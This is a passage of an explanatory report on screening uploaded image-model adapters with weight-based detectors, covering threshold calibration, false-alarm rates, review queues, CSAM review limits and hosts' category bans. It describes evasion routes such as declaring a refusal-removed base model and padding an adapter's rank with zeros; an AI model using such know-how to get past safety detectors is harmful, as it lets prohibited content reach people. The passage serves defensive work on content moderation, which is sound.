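No single type of adapter is typical among these files. A fifth of them contain no attention matrices, so a detector that reads only those matrices, as the researchers' does by default, cannot score them. The labels also hide differences, because the researchers counted popular modified versions of SDXL, such as Pony and Illustrious, as SDXL.

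Information about training is much scarcer. One popular training program, used for 21% of the adapters, records details such as the learning rate and the optimiser. Another, used for 45%, records only the base model, the amount of training and a single trigger word. The remaining files vary in what they record. About half of the adapters with detailed records also changed the text encoder, which the researchers' detector does not examine.

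The mix also changes over time. On CivitAI, the share of not-safe-for-work content rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024, according to a summary of Fraunhofer AISEC's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. A reference population from the start of that period would poorly represent uploads at the end.

Even a modest shift in scores can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless adapters follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. If a change in popular software raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4%. On a collection of 63,288 harmless adapters, the number of flags would rise from about 630 to about 2,100. The host would see this increase, but couldn't tell whether harm had become more common without checking a sample of the flags. A downward shift is harder to notice, because the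 host sees fewer flags while the detector misses more harmful adapters.

### Calibrating by base model, rank and training method

The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of similar adapters. Grouping them by base model is the obvious first step, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that each new model family needs its own labelled adapters.

Closely related base models may be able to use the same detector. Han and colleagues trained their encoder on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters of the same rank for version 1.5. The AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.893 for an encoder trained on version 1.5. A measure of its yes-or-no answers fell slightly more, from 50.2 to 48.1 out of 100. The ranking carried over almost completely, but a host should still recheck the threshold.

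The host also has to verify the base model that an uploader declares. In Hurtado's experiments, accidentally confusing two clean versions of a base model did not prevent detection. But when the declared base was a model with its refusals removed, the upload differed less from it, and both models tested this way escaped detection. Hurtado recommends comparing uploads only with base models signed by their publishers.

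A threshold set at one rank can fail at another, as it did in Lelle's experiments. However, an uploader can change a file's rank without changing the adapter's effect. For example, adding a column of zeros to B and any row to A turns a rank-16 file into a rank-17 file with the same product BA. Counting the singular values of BA that are not effectively zero detects this padding.

The training method is harder to establish because few files record it in detail, though the weights may help identify it. Paul's classifiers perfectly separated every pair of the four main groups of adapters, so a host could try using such a classifier to choose the threshold for an upload. But the tests were small, and such a classifier has to assign an adapter made by an unfamiliar method to one of the groups it was trained on.

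Splitting a real collection also quickly produces groups that are too small. The collection surveyed by Africa and colleagues includes about 2,500 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If rank and adapted matrices were independent of the base model and of each other, only about 17 of these adapters would have rank 64 and change only attention matrices. Using the highest score among 17 harmless adapters as the threshold would wrongly flag about 1 in 18 new harmless ones. The host could merge neighbouring groups, train more harmless adapters of the scarce type, or accept a cruder threshold.

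Some adapters will fit no group. The host should record these as unscored, because a score means little without a comparison. It is better to send them to a separate review queue than to approve or reject them automatically. Automatic approval would let uploaders easily avoid screening, and automatic rejection would penalise anyone who tries a new base model or method. The host could run a behavioural test before review if one is lawful and the adapter's task is known. If a type becomes common, the host can use the reviewed examples to calibrate a new group. The queue could be long, since Africa and colleagues could not determine the rank of 8.5% of their collection, or about 5,400 files.

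### Ordering reviews and blocking uploads

The effect of flagging depends on how the host uses the flags. If the host receives 100,000 uploads, with 1 in 1,000 harmful, and blocks every flagged one, it stops 85 harmful adapters and 2,198 harmless ones. The makers of the harmless adapters are harmed most. They lose their audience and may face an accusation they can't easily disprove, because a score doesn't identify anything specific they did wrong. People who would have used those adapters lose them too.

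If the host sends the flagged uploads to reviewers, they examine 2,283 files and find 85 harmful ones, or about one in 27. If they chose files at random, they would find one in 1,000. The score can therefore make reviewers 37 times as productive, even though it would be too unreliable to justify blocking uploads. The host has to pay the reviewers, and if it holds flagged files until they are checked, people who uploaded harmless files have to wait. If it publishes the files in the meantime, a harmful adapter could hurt people before reviewers find it.

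Under either policy, the host fails to flag 15 harmful adapters. It could get some idea of how many it misses by reviewing a small random sample of low-scoring uploads, but it would need a large sample to find many cases this rare.

Reviewers can work without a threshold by starting with the highest scores and continuing for as long as they have time. A shift that raises every score equally then doesn't change their workload. But scores from different groups are not directly comparable, so the host should first convert each score to its percentile within its own group.

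The researchers mostly favour review too. Hurtado writes that a flag should prompt "review rather than rejection", and Han and colleagues describe tools that inspect weights as aids to analysis, not final judgements. Africa and colleagues suggest using their detector's confidence to choose which adapters people examine first, alongside checks of descriptions and known illegal images.

Review is hardest for child sexual abuse material, because the reviewer can't lawfully check an adapter by generating images. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, Gaussian probing wrongly classified 4.21% of ordinary FLUX adapters as prohibited. At that rate, it would misclassify about 1,800 of the roughly 42,700 FLUX adapters in Africa and colleagues' collection if all were ordinary. Reviewers would have to decide each case from the description, sample images, training records, the uploader's history or a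 second detector. A host might reasonably hold flagged files while it checks them, because missing a prohibited adapter would be serious, but treating every flag as proof would wrongly accuse many people.

Hosts do not currently appear to rely on weight scores. According to Africa and colleagues, they typically use descriptions, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that CivitAI has altered the models in its own online image generator to prevent them from producing child sexual abuse material, but depends on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful uploads.

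Hosts do block whole categories of models. In 2025 CivitAI banned models designed to imitate real people, which it attributed partly to new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site also faced pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised to save the removed models and upload them to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred them in batches. The ban therefore moved many of the files to Hugging Face, where they changed the population against which any new upload would be compared.
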